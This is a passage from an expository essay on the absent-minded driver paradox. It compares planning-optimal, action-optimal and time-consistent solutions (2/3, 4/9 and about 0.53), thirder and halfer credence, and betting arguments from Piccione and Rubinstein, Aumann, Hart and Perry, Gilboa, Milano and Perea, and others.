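A small change in the driver's rule alters what he does at both X and Y. When he plans in the bar, he counts the change at Y only for the fraction q of trips that reach Y. At an intersection, he assigns X and Y probabilities in the ratio 1 to q, so he gives the two changes the same relative weights as he does in the bar. A trip includes 1 + q intersections on average, so multiplying the effect per intersection by 1 + q gives the effect per trip.

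A planning-optimal rule is therefore always action-optimal. If the best plan is some probability between 0 and 1, V has zero slope there, so the line at the intersection is flat and the driver cannot gain by changing the present turn. If the best plan is always to exit, V cannot be rising at p = 0, so the line does not rise either and exiting is best. If the best plan is always to continue, V cannot be falling at p = 1, so the line does not fall and continuing is best.

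Aumann and colleagues call this a general phenomenon. It also holds for the passenger in their companion note, whose car continues with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections. At either one, he may pay $30 for a ticket that brings him $100 if the car passes both. Buying at every intersection gains him an average of $5 per trip. Judged at an intersection, each ticket gains him an average of $3.33. He reaches 1.5 intersections per trip on average, so the figures agree, and buying is the best rule from both standpoints. Segal and Dimitri, independently of each other, also developed the driver's example in this direction, and their work led to a theorem about consistent choice for a large class of finite problems without chance moves.

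The result depends on how the agent's information is arranged. In the standard model, each decision point belongs to exactly one information set. Board drops that assumption in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, which allows for an agent who thinks he may be at X when he is at Y, but rules out being at Y when he is at X. Board constructs a case of this type in which a planning-optimal strategy is not action-optimal, and shows that an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

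### No answer without a coin, and sometimes too many

The identity concerns the slope of V, not its value, so a driver who checks only his present turn can find out whether a small change in his rule would help, but not whether a very different rule would do better. Both main weaknesses of action-optimality come from this limitation.

The problem is easiest to see when the driver has no coin and must either always exit or always continue. If he always exits at the other intersection, continuing here is worth 4 and exiting is worth 0 (top row of the table). If he always continues there, exiting here is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1 (bottom row). Under either rule, he does better by doing the opposite here, so neither rule is action-optimal. Wei Dai lists this among the drawbacks of the test, since always continuing is still the better of the two plans. The proof above doesn't apply here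 because it assumes that the driver can choose any p. At p = 1 the slope of V is −2, so he would do better by continuing slightly less often, but he can't do that without a coin.

The weakness matters to anyone who, like Piccione and Rubinstein, takes seriously the case where the driver has no coin. It is hard to see why an agent should have no rational choice just because he lacks a random device.

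The opposite difficulty arises when the payoffs are 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for passing both. If the driver always exits, he is certain on reaching an intersection that it is X, because he never gets as far as Y. Continuing would lead him to exit at Y and get 0, so he exits. If he always continues, he is equally likely to be at either intersection. Exiting then yields 1/2 on average and continuing yields 2, so he continues. Both rules are action-optimal, although always exiting yields 1 and always continuing yields 2.

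A third rule, continuing with probability 1/4, is also action-optimal. The planning payoff here is 1 − p + 2p², which has zero slope at p = 1/4. A driver who follows this rule has no reason to change his present turn, because exiting and continuing are each worth 0.8 to him. Yet the rule averages 7/8 per trip, the lowest of any rule, so action-optimality alone cannot define a good choice.

### Coordination in the bar

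Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that, because the driver is absent-minded, coordination "can take place only before he starts out". A driver who always exits could do better only by changing both turns together, and at an intersection he can change just one. In the bar he can choose among all the rules, so he will choose the one that pays 2. On this reading, the driver uses action-optimality to check that he won't want to change his existing plan once he is on the road.

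That is a good answer for a driver who made a plan. A driver without one can still do the planning calculation on the road, and he will find that always continuing has the highest payoff. He knows he will reason the same way at the other intersection, and if he continues there, continuing here is best. So the planning calculation selects the rule, and that rule passes the action-optimal test without a bar.

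The driver needs to coordinate in advance only when several plans tie for best. If leaving at the first exit also had a payoff of 2, always exiting and always continuing would be equally good. A driver who chose between them separately at each intersection might continue at X and exit at Y, for a payoff of 0. The planning calculation doesn't determine which rule he should use, so he has to choose one beforehand.

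Piccione and Rubinstein accept that the assumptions behind action-optimality are plausible, but deny that they are the only way to understand the problem. They answer the remark about a psychic process by asking what process leads a decision-maker to believe that a change in his current action is a one-shot event and no evidence about his future behaviour, when he knows that identical circumstances will arise again.

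The retort is not decisive against a driver who uses the 2/3 rule, because he does not expect to depart from it at either intersection. He only asks whether departing at one would raise his expected payoff, and finds that it would not. The retort would be decisive against a driver who expected to depart from his rule at one intersection and keep to it at the other, because that contradicts Aumann, Hart and Perry's own second observation. It is harder to settle whether he should hold his choice at the other intersection fixed while he asks. Under causal decision theory he should, since his choice at this intersection has no effect on his choice at the other. On an evidential view he should not, because one choice is good evidence of the other. Aumann, Hart and Perry's calculation thus combines thirder credence with causal decision theory, and someone who rejects either has no reason to accept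 it.

They also complain that Piccione and Rubinstein "have yet to adduce an explicit scenario that does display a paradox". Piccione and Rubinstein answer that nobody could meet the same demand for the old puzzle about a barber who shaves exactly the people who don't shave themselves. If a scenario must follow from assumptions that already guarantee consistent behaviour, by definition no scenario will display a paradox.

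### Gilboa's two agents

Gilboa gets the same figure by describing the problem differently. He holds that an information set should never contain more than one decision point on the same path. He replaces the driver with two agents who share the driver's interests. Each is equally likely to be the one who acts at X, and if that agent continues, the other acts at Y. Neither knows whether he is acting first or second, and neither controls the other. Each agent acts at most once per trip, so the problem no longer involves absentmindedness.

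If one agent continues with probability p and the other with probability q, their average payoff is 2p + 2q − 3pq, which is half of the numerator in Aumann, Hart and Perry's formula. The agent who continues with probability p acts first on half of all trips and second on a further q/2 of them. By ordinary conditional probability, when he has to act, the chance that he is acting first is 1/(1 + q). His expected payoff is then [4p + 4q − 6pq]/(1 + q), which matches their full formula. Gilboa's version therefore gives thirder credence a standard derivation, without any special rule for an agent who visits one information set twice. Someone who rejects the two-agent description can also reject the derivation.

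An equilibrium of this game is a pair of rules such that neither agent can gain by changing only his own. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both agents continue with probability 2/3. In an asymmetric equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. On half of the trips the exiting agent acts first and they get 0. On the other half he acts second and they get 4. The average is 2, well above the 4/3 that the driver can achieve, and Piccione and Rubinstein cite this as an objection to the model. Gilboa can exclude that equilibrium by allowing only symmetric solutions, which is a natural restriction because the driver can't know which of the two agents he is. But the restriction comes from the original story, and the two-agent game itself doesn't require both agents to follow the same rule.

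Piccione and Rubinstein's larger complaint is that Gilboa presents his game as the correct formulation. They think a game should describe either the physical situation or how the players perceive it, and they find that his does neither. They cannot believe that anybody in the driver's position would think of himself as two selves, equally likely to act first, each taking the other as given. They add that describing the driver as separate agents rules out by definition that he controls his future turn, so the formalisation removes the paradox. This last point seems right, because Gilboa's game clearly represents the claim that the driver controls only one turn but gives no independent reason to believe it.

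Later mathematical work evidently shows that Gilboa's game is well defined within a general theory, but it has not settled Piccione and Rubinstein's doubt about whether the game describes the driver. In *Decision making in stochastic extensive form I* (2024), Emanuel Rapsch represents Gilboa's model as a "stochastic decision forest", a collection of decision trees that accounts for the different possible outcomes of chance. Rapsch proves that this forest is not "order consistent", which fits Gilboa's story, where the same agent moves first in one tree and second in the other. The companion paper, *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (2024), builds a full set of game rules on the forest. A version of both papers appears in the dissertation *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025).

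### Battigalli's limit on replanning

In *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, Battigalli (1997) asks what a forgetful person can change when she reconsiders a plan with several stages. In his main example, she can take 3 at once or play a game of chance. If she plays, she receives 2 and sees which of two equally likely results, l or r, occurred. She can then keep the 2 or gamble it. If she gambles, she forgets the result and must then choose Left or Right. Left pays 5 if the result was l, Right pays 6 if it was r, and the wrong choice leaves her with nothing.

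Her best plan is to play, stop after l, gamble after r and then choose Right, for an average of 4. If l comes up, though, she might consider gambling after all and choosing Left, to get 5 instead of 2. On the usual definition, this makes her plan time inconsistent. Battigalli finds that conclusion hard to make sense of, because the player cannot carry out the change. By the time she chooses between Left and Right, she will have forgotten the result and will not have noticed any departure from her plan. She will therefore conclude that r came up, choose Right, and lose everything.

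Battigalli proposes a test called *constrained time consistency*. Someone who reconsiders may change her present action and her behaviour at information sets that she would never reach under her plan, because reaching one would show her that she had left the plan. Everywhere else she must expect to follow the plan. Battigalli proves that every optimal plan passes this test. Some worse plans also pass, such as gambling only after l and then choosing Left, which averages 3.5. He argues that a plan both lists instructions and coordinates what a person expects of herself at different points. This helps explain why Aumann, Hart and Perry assign coordination to the planning stage.

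The driver has a single information set and always reaches it, so by Battigalli's test he controls only his present turn. For absentminded cases, Battigalli adopts Aumann, Hart and Perry's definition, under which the driver takes as given what his "twin selves" do. Battigalli says he has nothing to add to that discussion.

Piccione and Rubinstein agree that the test suits a team whose members cannot communicate well, but they point out that someone who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but able to tell them whether to fire. Similarly, a person may forget a detailed report but remember what she decided to do about it. This is a fair criticism of Battigalli's example, where remembering "choose Left" would be enough. It is weaker when applied to the driver. If he carried a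 new order from X to Y and noticed it, he would know that he had already passed an intersection, so he would no longer be absentminded in the way the problem requires.

### Halpern's first visit, and Rabinowicz

Joseph Halpern's *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997) lets the driver reset his policy for the whole trip, rather than only the present turn, but restricts when he can do so. As Piccione and Rubinstein describe Halpern's notion of "gt-consistency", a decision-maker replans only on his first visit to an information set, and when he reviews his strategy he believes that this is the first visit. The driver therefore sets α = 1, faces the same problem he faced in the bar, and arrives at 2/3.

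A driver who can change both turns together doesn't get stuck with an inferior rule. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, a driver who had planned always to exit would, at the first intersection, switch to always continuing. Halpern shows that for a class of problems with "partial recall", which includes the driver's, a strategy is time consistent under these assumptions if and only if it is optimal. Action-optimality gives only half of this equivalence, because every optimal strategy is action-optimal but some inferior strategies are too.

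The weak point is the assumption that the driver is sure he is at X whenever he reviews his plan, which Piccione and Rubinstein find hard to make sense of. They consider one possible justification, that a driver who wants to change his plan infers that he has not had the opportunity before, since he would have taken it. But then he should also draw an inference when he does *not* want to change it. A driver who reviews the 2/3 rule and confirms it would have confirmed it at X too, so he may be at Y. This objection is strong because the driver who keeps to the best plan is the one whose reasoning Halpern needs to explain. The assumption is easier to defend as a stipulation about when replanning is possible than as something the driver could work out.

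Rabinowicz wrote in 2003, after that exchange, so Piccione and Rubinstein did not answer him in their reply. His analysis differs slightly from Aumann, Hart and Perry's, but their figures show how the driver's evaluation can change on the road, as Rabinowicz holds, without giving the driver a reason to abandon his plan. In the bar, the 2/3 rule is worth 4/3. At an intersection, the driver values his prospects more highly, at 1.6, but they are worth 1.6 whether he exits or continues.

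### When other people are playing

Restricting a player to her present action has a further advantage in games with several players. In *On equilibria in games with imperfect recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2019) extend the multiselves approach to any number of players and prove that every finite game has at least one multiselves equilibrium. They also find it hard to make sense of the idea that a player with imperfect recall can control her future actions.

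An ordinary equilibrium, in which each player's whole behavioural strategy is best against the others', may not exist. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) give an example based on matching pennies in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*. Bob's coin starts heads up and he decides whether to turn it over. If he sees heads, he can't remember whether he has already decided, so he decides again, and he is penalised if he turns the coin after first leaving it. No pair of behavioural strategies for Bob and his opponent Alice is an equilibrium. Fox and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the set of best responses. In the tied problem above, for example, always exiting and always continuing are both best, but every mixture between them is worse. For a player who chooses only her present action, the payoff is a straight line in p, so her best responses are either a single endpoint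 or the whole range, with no gap.

Cole Wittbrodt's *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2026) applies the same restriction to negotiations with a deadline, building on Aumann, Hart and Perry's account of the driver. In the basic model, a proposer has a fixed number of periods in which to offer one of two deals. She prefers one deal and the respondent prefers the other, but both prefer either deal to none. The respondent cannot tell which period it is. His probability of accepting the deal he likes less must be best for him now, given what he would do in later periods.

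With perfect recall, the respondent would accept anything at the deadline, so the proposer would get her preferred deal at once. An absentminded respondent may refuse a last-minute offer because he doesn't know that it is the last. If both sides are patient enough, there are three kinds of equilibrium: they agree immediately on the proposer's preferred deal, they agree immediately on the respondent's, or the respondent accepts the deal he likes less only some of the time. In the third kind, if the proposer values her preferred deal at 4 and the other at 3, the respondent accepts with probability 3/4 in each period, so there is a one-in-four chance that they don't agree in the first period.

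Wittbrodt's equivalence theorem compares this respondent with one who commits before the talks to a single probability of acceptance and uses it throughout. The same pairs of strategies can occur in equilibrium in both cases. For a lone driver, the equivalence holds in only one direction, because a bad rule can also be action-optimal. Bargaining differs because the proposer adjusts her offers to the respondent's rule. Suppose there are three periods and the respondent accepts every offer. Even if he expected a concession in the last period, he would have no reason to reject the present offer, because the proposer would repeat it in the next period and he would accept it then. His rule could therefore be a poor one against those offers. But a proposer who knows that he accepts everything will never concede, and if she never concedes, he can do no better than accept every offer.

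The theorem also means that the respondent need not forget anything. Wittbrodt's example is a bargaining committee with a standing mandate that lists the deals it may accept, however late in the talks it is. Its members may know the date and still be as hard to pressure at the deadline as someone who has lost track of time.

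## The view that the driver should revise the plan at the intersection

When the driver reviews his plan on the road, he has no reason to abandon the 2/3 rule if he can change only the turn in front of him, but he does if he can also change what he will do at the next intersection. The answers 4/9 and about 0.53 both come from giving him this wider choice, and both assume that he will use the probability of continuing he picks now at any later intersection too. Piccione and Rubinstein describe this as the axiom that only one self resides in the information set. They find it as intuitive as the assumption that he controls only the present turn, and consider neither universally valid.

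The driver has some reason to accept the axiom, since he will reason the same way at Y as at X. He reaches 0.53 if he treats a decision to continue more often as a sign that he has already continued once, and 4/9 if he does not.

### The plan that survives its own review

Suppose that the driver arrives at an intersection with a plan to continue with probability q. Thirder credence gives α = 1/(1+q). He keeps α at that value while he looks for a better plan, because it depends on how he has been driving so far. Piccione and Rubinstein's formula for his best new plan is p = (7α − 3)/(6α), and substituting for α turns it into

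p = 2/3 − q/2.

| Plan on arrival, q | Probability that this is X | Best new plan, p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 4/9 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

In Piccione and Rubinstein's sense, a plan is time consistent if the driver cannot find a better one for the rest of the trip. The revised probability of continuing, q, must therefore equal the original probability, p. This happens only at 4/9, so he exits with probability 5/9. Each revision moves the probability to the other side of 4/9 and halves its distance from 4/9, so repeated revisions would converge there. With halfer credence, the only time-consistent plan is p = 1/2.

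Piccione and Rubinstein call this a very strong criterion and say that it is not based on a model of how people decide at each information set. The criterion assumes that the driver can commit to a future course of action. They add that if he knows he may revise again at the next intersection, it is naive of him to expect the new plan to last. This seems to be the best argument for 4/9, because a driver at 4/9 is right about what he will do next, while a driver who switches from 2/3 to 1/3 is wrong, since he would want to switch again.

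However, the driver would stick with a 4/9 probability of continuing only if he reconsiders both turns together. If he can change only the present turn and uses 4/9 at the other intersection, he expects about 2.15 from continuing and 1.23 from exiting, so he would continue for certain. Those who think he controls only one turn will also say that reconsidering both counts the benefit of exiting at Y twice.

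### Lipman, Binmore and a program with two keys

In their reply to the symposium, Piccione and Rubinstein credit Barton Lipman with describing a driver who assumes that the full strategy he picks will govern both the present occasion and any later one. They also say that Lipman and Ken Binmore argue that a strategy other than the planning-optimal one can be reasonable. In *More Absentmindedness* (1997), Lipman objects to the idea that there is one true way to model how an agent with imperfect recall perceives his situation. If he is right, 4/9 is a legitimate answer for a driver who sees his choice as covering the rest of the trip. Binmore expected the right way to proceed to remain mysterious until theorists had satisfactory algorithmic models of the players.

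Piccione and Rubinstein's reply contains a small model of this sort. At each intersection, the driver runs a program that takes in the three payoffs and computes the rational probability of continuing. He then types Y or N. If he types Y, the program continues with the probability it computed. If he types N, it erases itself and installs a program that always continues with some other stated probability, p*. Intuitively, a rational driver should type Y whatever p* is, since the first program has already computed the rational answer.

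If the program's answer is 2/3 and the driver believes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection, he does better by typing N whenever p* is between 0 and 2/3. The only answer that never gives him a reason to type N is 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein mistakenly call this the strategy to "continue" with probability 5/9, although earlier in the same reply they correctly give 5/9 as the probability of exiting. If the program continued with probability 5/9, the driver would have a reason to type N, because he would prefer a replacement with p* = 7/18.

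They admit that it is easy to find a test that 4/9 fails. If the N key replaced the program for the present turn only, the driver would press it whenever p* was above 4/9. So which answer passes depends on what the key changes, which the story of the driver does not specify.

### Letting the belief move with the choice

The answer of about 0.53 comes from letting α vary with p. If the driver supposes that he also continued with probability p at X, his α is 1/(1+p), using the new plan instead of the old one. With that substitution, his expected payoff becomes

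[(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)]/(1 + p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

The slope is zero when 8 − 12p − 6p² = 0, or (p + 1)² = 7/3. The best policy is therefore p = √(7/3) − 1, about 0.53.

This value is higher than 4/9 because the driver would rather be at Y. With p = 4/9, his expected payoff is about 2.67 at Y and 1.19 at X. When α depends on his choice of p, a higher p makes it more likely that he is at Y, which gives him an extra reason to continue.

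A causal decision theorist will reject that reason because, if the driver is at X, nothing he decides there can put him at Y now, even if choosing a certain policy would be evidence that he is at Y. An evidential decision theorist can accept the reason. Milano and Perea say their answer is the same as the evidential, thirder solution in Schwarz's *Lost memories and useless coins*, but that they reach it by different reasoning and that it does not depend on evidential decision theory.

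### Milano and Perea's first scenario

*Rational updating at the crossroads* (Milano and Perea, online 2023, print 2024) begins with a version of the problem that fits Savage's framework. Before setting out, the driver considers four possibilities: he will be absentminded at neither exit, at the first only, at the second only, or at both. Wherever he is absentminded, he drives past the exit even if he meant to turn off, and then forgets it.

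A plan to continue always takes him to the motel, for a payoff of 1. A plan to leave gets him home if he misses only the first exit and to the motel if he misses both. Otherwise it lands him in the disastrous area. Leaving is therefore the better plan if

4 × P(misses only the first) + P(misses both) > 1.

When he notices an exit, he learns that he will not miss both. His probabilities for the other three cases rise in proportion, so his preference between leaving and continuing stays the same. If he gave 0.25 to missing only the first exit and 0.1 to missing both, leaving is worth 1.1 in the bar and 1/0.9, or about 1.11, at an exit. Continuing is worth 1 in both places. Milano and Perea attribute this to Savage's sure-thing principle. If the driver misses both exits, his plan makes no difference, so ruling out that case cannot change which plan he prefers.

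The calculation is sound, but it applies to a driver who can overlook exits, whereas the original driver sees both and cannot tell them apart. If the new driver notices both exits, he should remember the first when he reaches the second. He could then continue at the first and leave at the second, but the model does not include that plan. Milano and Perea acknowledge that they have reformulated the problem, and they return to the original story in their second scenario.

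### Centred states and the update

In the second scenario, Milano and Perea divide the trip into two time periods, one for each exit. If the driver turns off at X, he spends the second period on the road to the disastrous area. Pairing the three destinations with the two periods gives six possibilities. They are called *centred* because each specifies both how the trip goes and which period the driver is in now. These six possibilities exclude one another, unlike "I am at X" and "I am at Y".

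p determines the probability of each destination, which Milano and Perea divide equally between the two periods. When the driver sees an exit, he rules out being in the second period of a trip to the disastrous area. He then rescales the other five probabilities so that they add up to 1. With p = 2/3, the figures are as follows.

| Where the trip ends | First period, before the update | Second period, before the update | Total after seeing an exit |
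|---|---|---|---|
| Motel | 2/9 | 2/9 | 8/15 |
| Home | 1/9 | 1/9 | 4/15 |
| Disastrous area | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/5 |

For any p, the totals after the update are 2p²/(1+p) for the motel, 2p(1−p)/(1+p) for home and (1−p)/(1+p) for the disastrous area. Weighting the payoffs of 1, 4 and 0 by these totals gives an expected payoff of (8p − 6p²)/(1+p). Milano and Perea's driver therefore maximises the same expression as before. His probability of being at X is 1/(1+p), the same as the thirder's.

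This makes it hard to see how Milano and Perea's answer can be independent of evidential decision theory. They put the candidate policy into the updated probabilities, so the driver's view of where he is changes with what he decides. If he instead updated on the plan he arrived with and then compared policies for the rest of the trip, he would get 4/9 from the same six states. Milano and Perea grant that acts and states are not independent in this scenario.

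Milano and Perea's starting probabilities are also questionable. In the bar, the driver knows that the trip has not begun, so he does not consider each period equally likely. They suggest imagining that nature picks the period at random. Someone placed in the trip at a random moment would learn something from seeing an exit, because he might have been on the road to the disastrous area instead. But the driver who leaves from the bar was certain to see an exit.

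Milano and Perea show that the driver would arrive at 2/3 again if he updated differently. He could assign all the probability of a trip to the disastrous area to the first period of that trip, so that seeing an exit rules out nothing. Or he could use *imaging*, which moves the probability of an eliminated state to the most similar remaining state, here the first period of the same trip. Both methods leave the probabilities of the three destinations as they were in the bar. Milano and Perea reject both methods because they expose the driver to a certain loss.

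### The betting argument

A *Dutch strategy* is a series of bets that together guarantee a loss, even though the person accepts each one given his beliefs at the time. Milano and Perea consider two bets on whether the trip ends safely (at home or at the motel) or in the disastrous area. The driver is offered the first bet in the bar and the second at every exit he reaches, so he takes the second bet twice on a trip that ends safely and once on a trip that does not.

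In the bar, his probability of a safe ending is p. Let s be his probability of a safe ending when he sees an exit. Milano and Perea prove that no pair of bets of this form can guarantee him a loss if and only if

s/(1 − s) = 2p/(1 − p).

His odds on a safe ending must double when he sees an exit, and under their update they do.

Their proof shows how to exploit anyone who breaks this rule. Suppose a driver with p = 2/3 leaves s at 2/3, as a halfer does. In the bar he accepts a bet that wins him 2 if the trip ends safely and costs him 3.5 if it doesn't. At each exit he reaches, he accepts a bet that costs him 1.25 if the trip ends safely and wins him 3 if it doesn't. Each bet has an expected gain of 1/6 by his beliefs at the time. If the trip ends safely, he wins 2 on the bar bet and loses 2.5 on two exit bets. If it doesn't, he loses 3.5 on the bar bet and wins 3 on one exit bet. He loses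 0.5 overall in both cases. A driver with s = 4/5 would refuse the bet at the exit.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already used repeated bets to argue against halfer credence in 1997. In their example, a fair chance move determines whether someone visits an information set once or twice. At each visit, a halfer accepts a bet that wins him $1.10 if he is on the single-visit branch and loses him $1 if he is not. He loses twice on the two-visit branch, so overall he has an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2.

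The theorem limits what the driver may believe but does not determine his plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver continues with probability 2/3 and has thirder credence. At an exit he gives 2/5 to being at Y, where he is already safe, and another 2/5 to being at X and about to continue. His s is therefore 4/5, as the theorem requires. A driver with thirder credence who continues with probability 4/9 also satisfies the theorem, with s = 8/13. Milano and Perea claim in their abstract that their solution is the only one that guarantees immunity, but they state more fully that it is the only plan that is both immune and optimal once the driver sees an exit. The optimality condition alone selects 0.53, and it relies on the disputed way of valuing policies.

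Whether the driver should double his odds also depends on how often he bets. Doubled odds are right for a bet offered at every exit, but not for every bet on how the trip will end. If a bookmaker offered the second bet only at X, the driver would take it once on every trip, and he should keep the odds he had in the bar. A driver who still set s at 4/5 would be open to a sure loss. He could protect himself if he knew the bookmaker's habits, because he could infer from the offer that he was at X.

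A more serious difficulty is that Milano and Perea treat betting and driving differently. They have the driver judge the bet at each exit separately because he has "no immediate control over his betting decision at the other time period". But they let one driving choice settle both turns. They even criticise the multiselves approach for holding the other turn fixed, arguing that both selves belong to one person and would probably change their choices together.

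If the driver also links his bets, the result reverses. The halfer in the example now expects to lose 2.5 if he ends safely, so he values accepting at every exit at −2/3 and refuses. The driver with s = 4/5 is now the one who can be made to lose for certain. He would accept a bet in the bar that costs him 2.5 if he ends safely and wins him 5.5 if he doesn't, and a bet at each exit that wins him 1 if he ends safely and costs him 6 if he doesn't. Together, these bets lose him 0.5 however the trip ends.

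If the driver links everything he does at the exits, he therefore needs s = p to be safe from bets of this form, and his best policy with those beliefs is 2/3. If he treats each exit separately, he needs the doubled odds, and 2/3 is the action-optimal rule. He gets 0.53 only if he links his turns but treats his bets separately, and Milano and Perea give no reason for doing this that would convince someone who doubted their answer.

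Linking the bets does not always prevent a loss either. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) constructs a set of bets that guarantees a loss in a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a related puzzle about someone who wakes without knowing whether she has woken before. Conitzer argues that evidential decision theorists accept these bets whether they are halfers or thirders, although adopting evidential decision theory was supposed to protect halfers from such losses.

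### Is the revised plan time consistent?

Milano and Perea claim that their driver is time consistent, although he prefers 2/3 in the bar and 0.53 at an exit. He is not time consistent by Piccione and Rubinstein's definition. If he arrives with a plan of 0.53 and holds α fixed, he should switch to about 0.40 by the formula p = 2/3 − q/2. Milano and Perea mean that a change of preference is not inconsistent if it results from updating correctly on new evidence. Their claim therefore depends on their argument that seeing an exit is new evidence.

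The driver also avoids a certain loss only if he already expects, while choosing 2/3 as the best plan, that he will not carry it out. If he believes while in the bar that he will follow 2/3, his odds on a safe ending are 2 to 1. If he then switches to 0.53 and updates as Milano and Perea recommend, his odds at the exit are about 2.2 to 1, well below the 4 to 1 that their theorem requires.

Milano and Perea consider what the driver should do if he could bind himself in advance, and find neither 2/3 nor 0.53 a rational choice. He would regret 2/3 when he reached an exit, and 0.53 is the worse policy as judged from the bar. Ulysses had a good reason to tie himself to the mast because he expected the sirens to make him irrational. Milano and Perea argue that the driver has no such reason, since he expects to reason well on the road. They add that keeping to 2/3 would expose him to a Dutch strategy,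 but their theorem does not support this, since a driver who follows 2/3 with s = 4/5 is immune.

They also explain why the driver need not adopt his later beliefs in advance. Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection requires a person's present beliefs to agree with what she expects to believe later. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 2004 that the principle can fail when "later" is not a *stopping time*, a moment that she can recognise when it comes. A son's first birthday is a stopping time for a parent who keeps track of the date, but the driver's arrival at X is not one for him because he does not know that he is there.

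This gives the driver in the bar a reason not to defer to his later self, and it weakens the case against binding himself to 2/3. The regret he foresees comes from beliefs he is not yet obliged to share. Milano and Perea themselves say that he should choose 2/3 if he must choose in the bar and can't change his plan later. They recommend 0.53 only if he is free to choose on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein derived 4/9 as the only time-consistent policy, then wrote that commitment to the planning-optimal strategy is "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

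## The view that the problem has no single right answer as stated

Piccione and Rubinstein endorsed commitment to the planning-optimal rule in their original paper, but added that they had no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. In their symposium reply, they said they were still confused, and concluded that decision theory and game theory "cannot give sharp answers" about problems like the driver's. They think people can reasonably analyse such problems in several ways, and that a formal theorist can at most clarify the logic of each.

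### What the game tree leaves open

The driver's tree consists of two decision points in one information set and three payoffs. Piccione and Rubinstein list four questions that it leaves open:

1. Which decisions can he make, and in particular, can he decide when to decide?
2. Does he plan before he sets out, or does he decide only when he has to act?
3. Can he change his strategy while carrying it out, and if he does, can he change it again?
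4. Can he use random devices?

The answers affect what is optimal only if the decision-maker lacks perfect recall. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass (2022) call one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples the match-nature game. It has the same structure as Battigalli's game of chance. A chance move goes left or right with equal probability, and the player sees the result. She can stop for a payoff of 2, or continue, in which case she forgets the result and has to guess it. If she guesses left, her payoff is 3 if correct and −2 if not. If she guesses right, it is 4 if correct and −6 if not.

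The best plan she can make beforehand is to stop if chance moves left, and to continue and guess "right" if it moves right, for an average of 3. If she could decide after seeing the chance move and later remember her decision, she would always continue and guess correctly, for an average of 3.5. The game tree is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which average she should expect.

Piccione and Rubinstein also identify problems in which some of these questions do not matter. They prove that, under two conditions, a plan is optimal if and only if the player never finds a reason to change it when she reconsiders all of it along the way. There must be no absentmindedness, and whenever a chance move separates two points that the player cannot tell apart, she must have passed through the same information sets on the way to both. A player who forgets only her own first move meets both conditions,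 but she can still get stuck with an inferior plan if she changes one choice at a time and treats the other as fixed.

Piccione and Rubinstein are not surprised that the paradox disappears once someone settles the open questions by assumption. They object that the experts' suggestions are "far from coinciding". Gilboa, for example, leaves out the planning stage, which Aumann, Hart and Perry, Battigalli and Halpern all include. The experts also disagree about how much of his behaviour the driver can reset at an intersection.

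### Confirm or replace

In Piccione and Rubinstein's test with the Y and N keys, the driver either confirms the program's rule or installs one that continues with probability p*. Suppose that the program computes 2/3, and that he believes he typed Y at any earlier intersection. With thirder credence, he is at X with probability 3/5. The 2/3 rule is worth 4/3 to him at X and 2 at Y, so typing Y is worth

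3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 1.6.

If N would install a fair coin, it is worth 1.25 at X and 2.5 at Y, so typing N is worth

3/5 × 1.25 + 2/5 × 2.5 = 1.75.

For any p*, typing N changes his expected payoff by 0.6p*(2 − 3p*), so he prefers N whenever p* is between 0 and 2/3. He must therefore either reject the answer he considers rational or accept what he believes is a lower expected payoff.

The result depends on his belief that he typed Y before. The replacement rule runs automatically, so a driver who typed N at intersection X would not face the question again at intersection Y. If he knows that he always types N, he can infer from the question that he is at X. The 2/3 rule is worth 4/3 there and the fair coin 1.25, so he should type Y. But a driver who always types Y does better by typing N. This is the same circularity as in the story without a coin, even though both programs can randomise.

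The test also gives the driver an external aid to memory, which Piccione and Rubinstein did not allow in the original problem. If he types N at X, the new program is still running at Y, so what he does at Y can depend on what he did at X even though he doesn't remember it. With a fair coin as the replacement, a driver who types N with probability 3/8 when asked averages about 1.38 per trip, compared with a maximum of 4/3 in the original problem. The test supports Piccione and Rubinstein's claim that small procedural details matter, but it is weaker evidence against using 2/3 in the original problem.

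The 4/9 rule passes this test, but Piccione and Rubinstein admit that it fails some others of this kind. The versions below differ in when the driver answers and what the N key replaces.

| When he answers, and what N replaces | When he types N if the program computes 2/3 | When he types N if the program computes 4/9 |
|---|---|---|
| In the bar; the rule for the whole trip | Never | If p* is between 4/9 and 8/9 |
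| At an intersection; the rule for this turn and any later one | If p* is between 0 and 2/3 | Never |
| At an intersection; the rule for this turn only | Never, since he is indifferent | If p* is above 4/9 |

The 2/3 rule passes two of these tests and the 4/9 rule passes one, but the count means little because anyone can invent more tests. Each rule passes when the answer key and the argument for that rule assume the driver has the same control over his turns, so the tests cannot settle how much control he has.

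### Modelling someone who forgets

Lipman denies that there is a single correct model of the driver that would settle the matter, but he was not hostile to the arguments for 2/3. In his note he observes that Gilboa's argument is essentially the same as that of Aumann, Hart and Perry, and he says Gilboa's version very clearly resolves the related puzzle of why the driver values his trip more highly on the road than in the bar.

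Piccione and Rubinstein fully agree that there is no single correct model. They see no reason to rule out in advance a driver who considers changing his plan for more than the present occasion. But they also complain that nobody would see himself as Gilboa's two agents, which implies that some models fit the story better than others. So even if there are several good models, someone who prefers one can still argue that the others fit badly.

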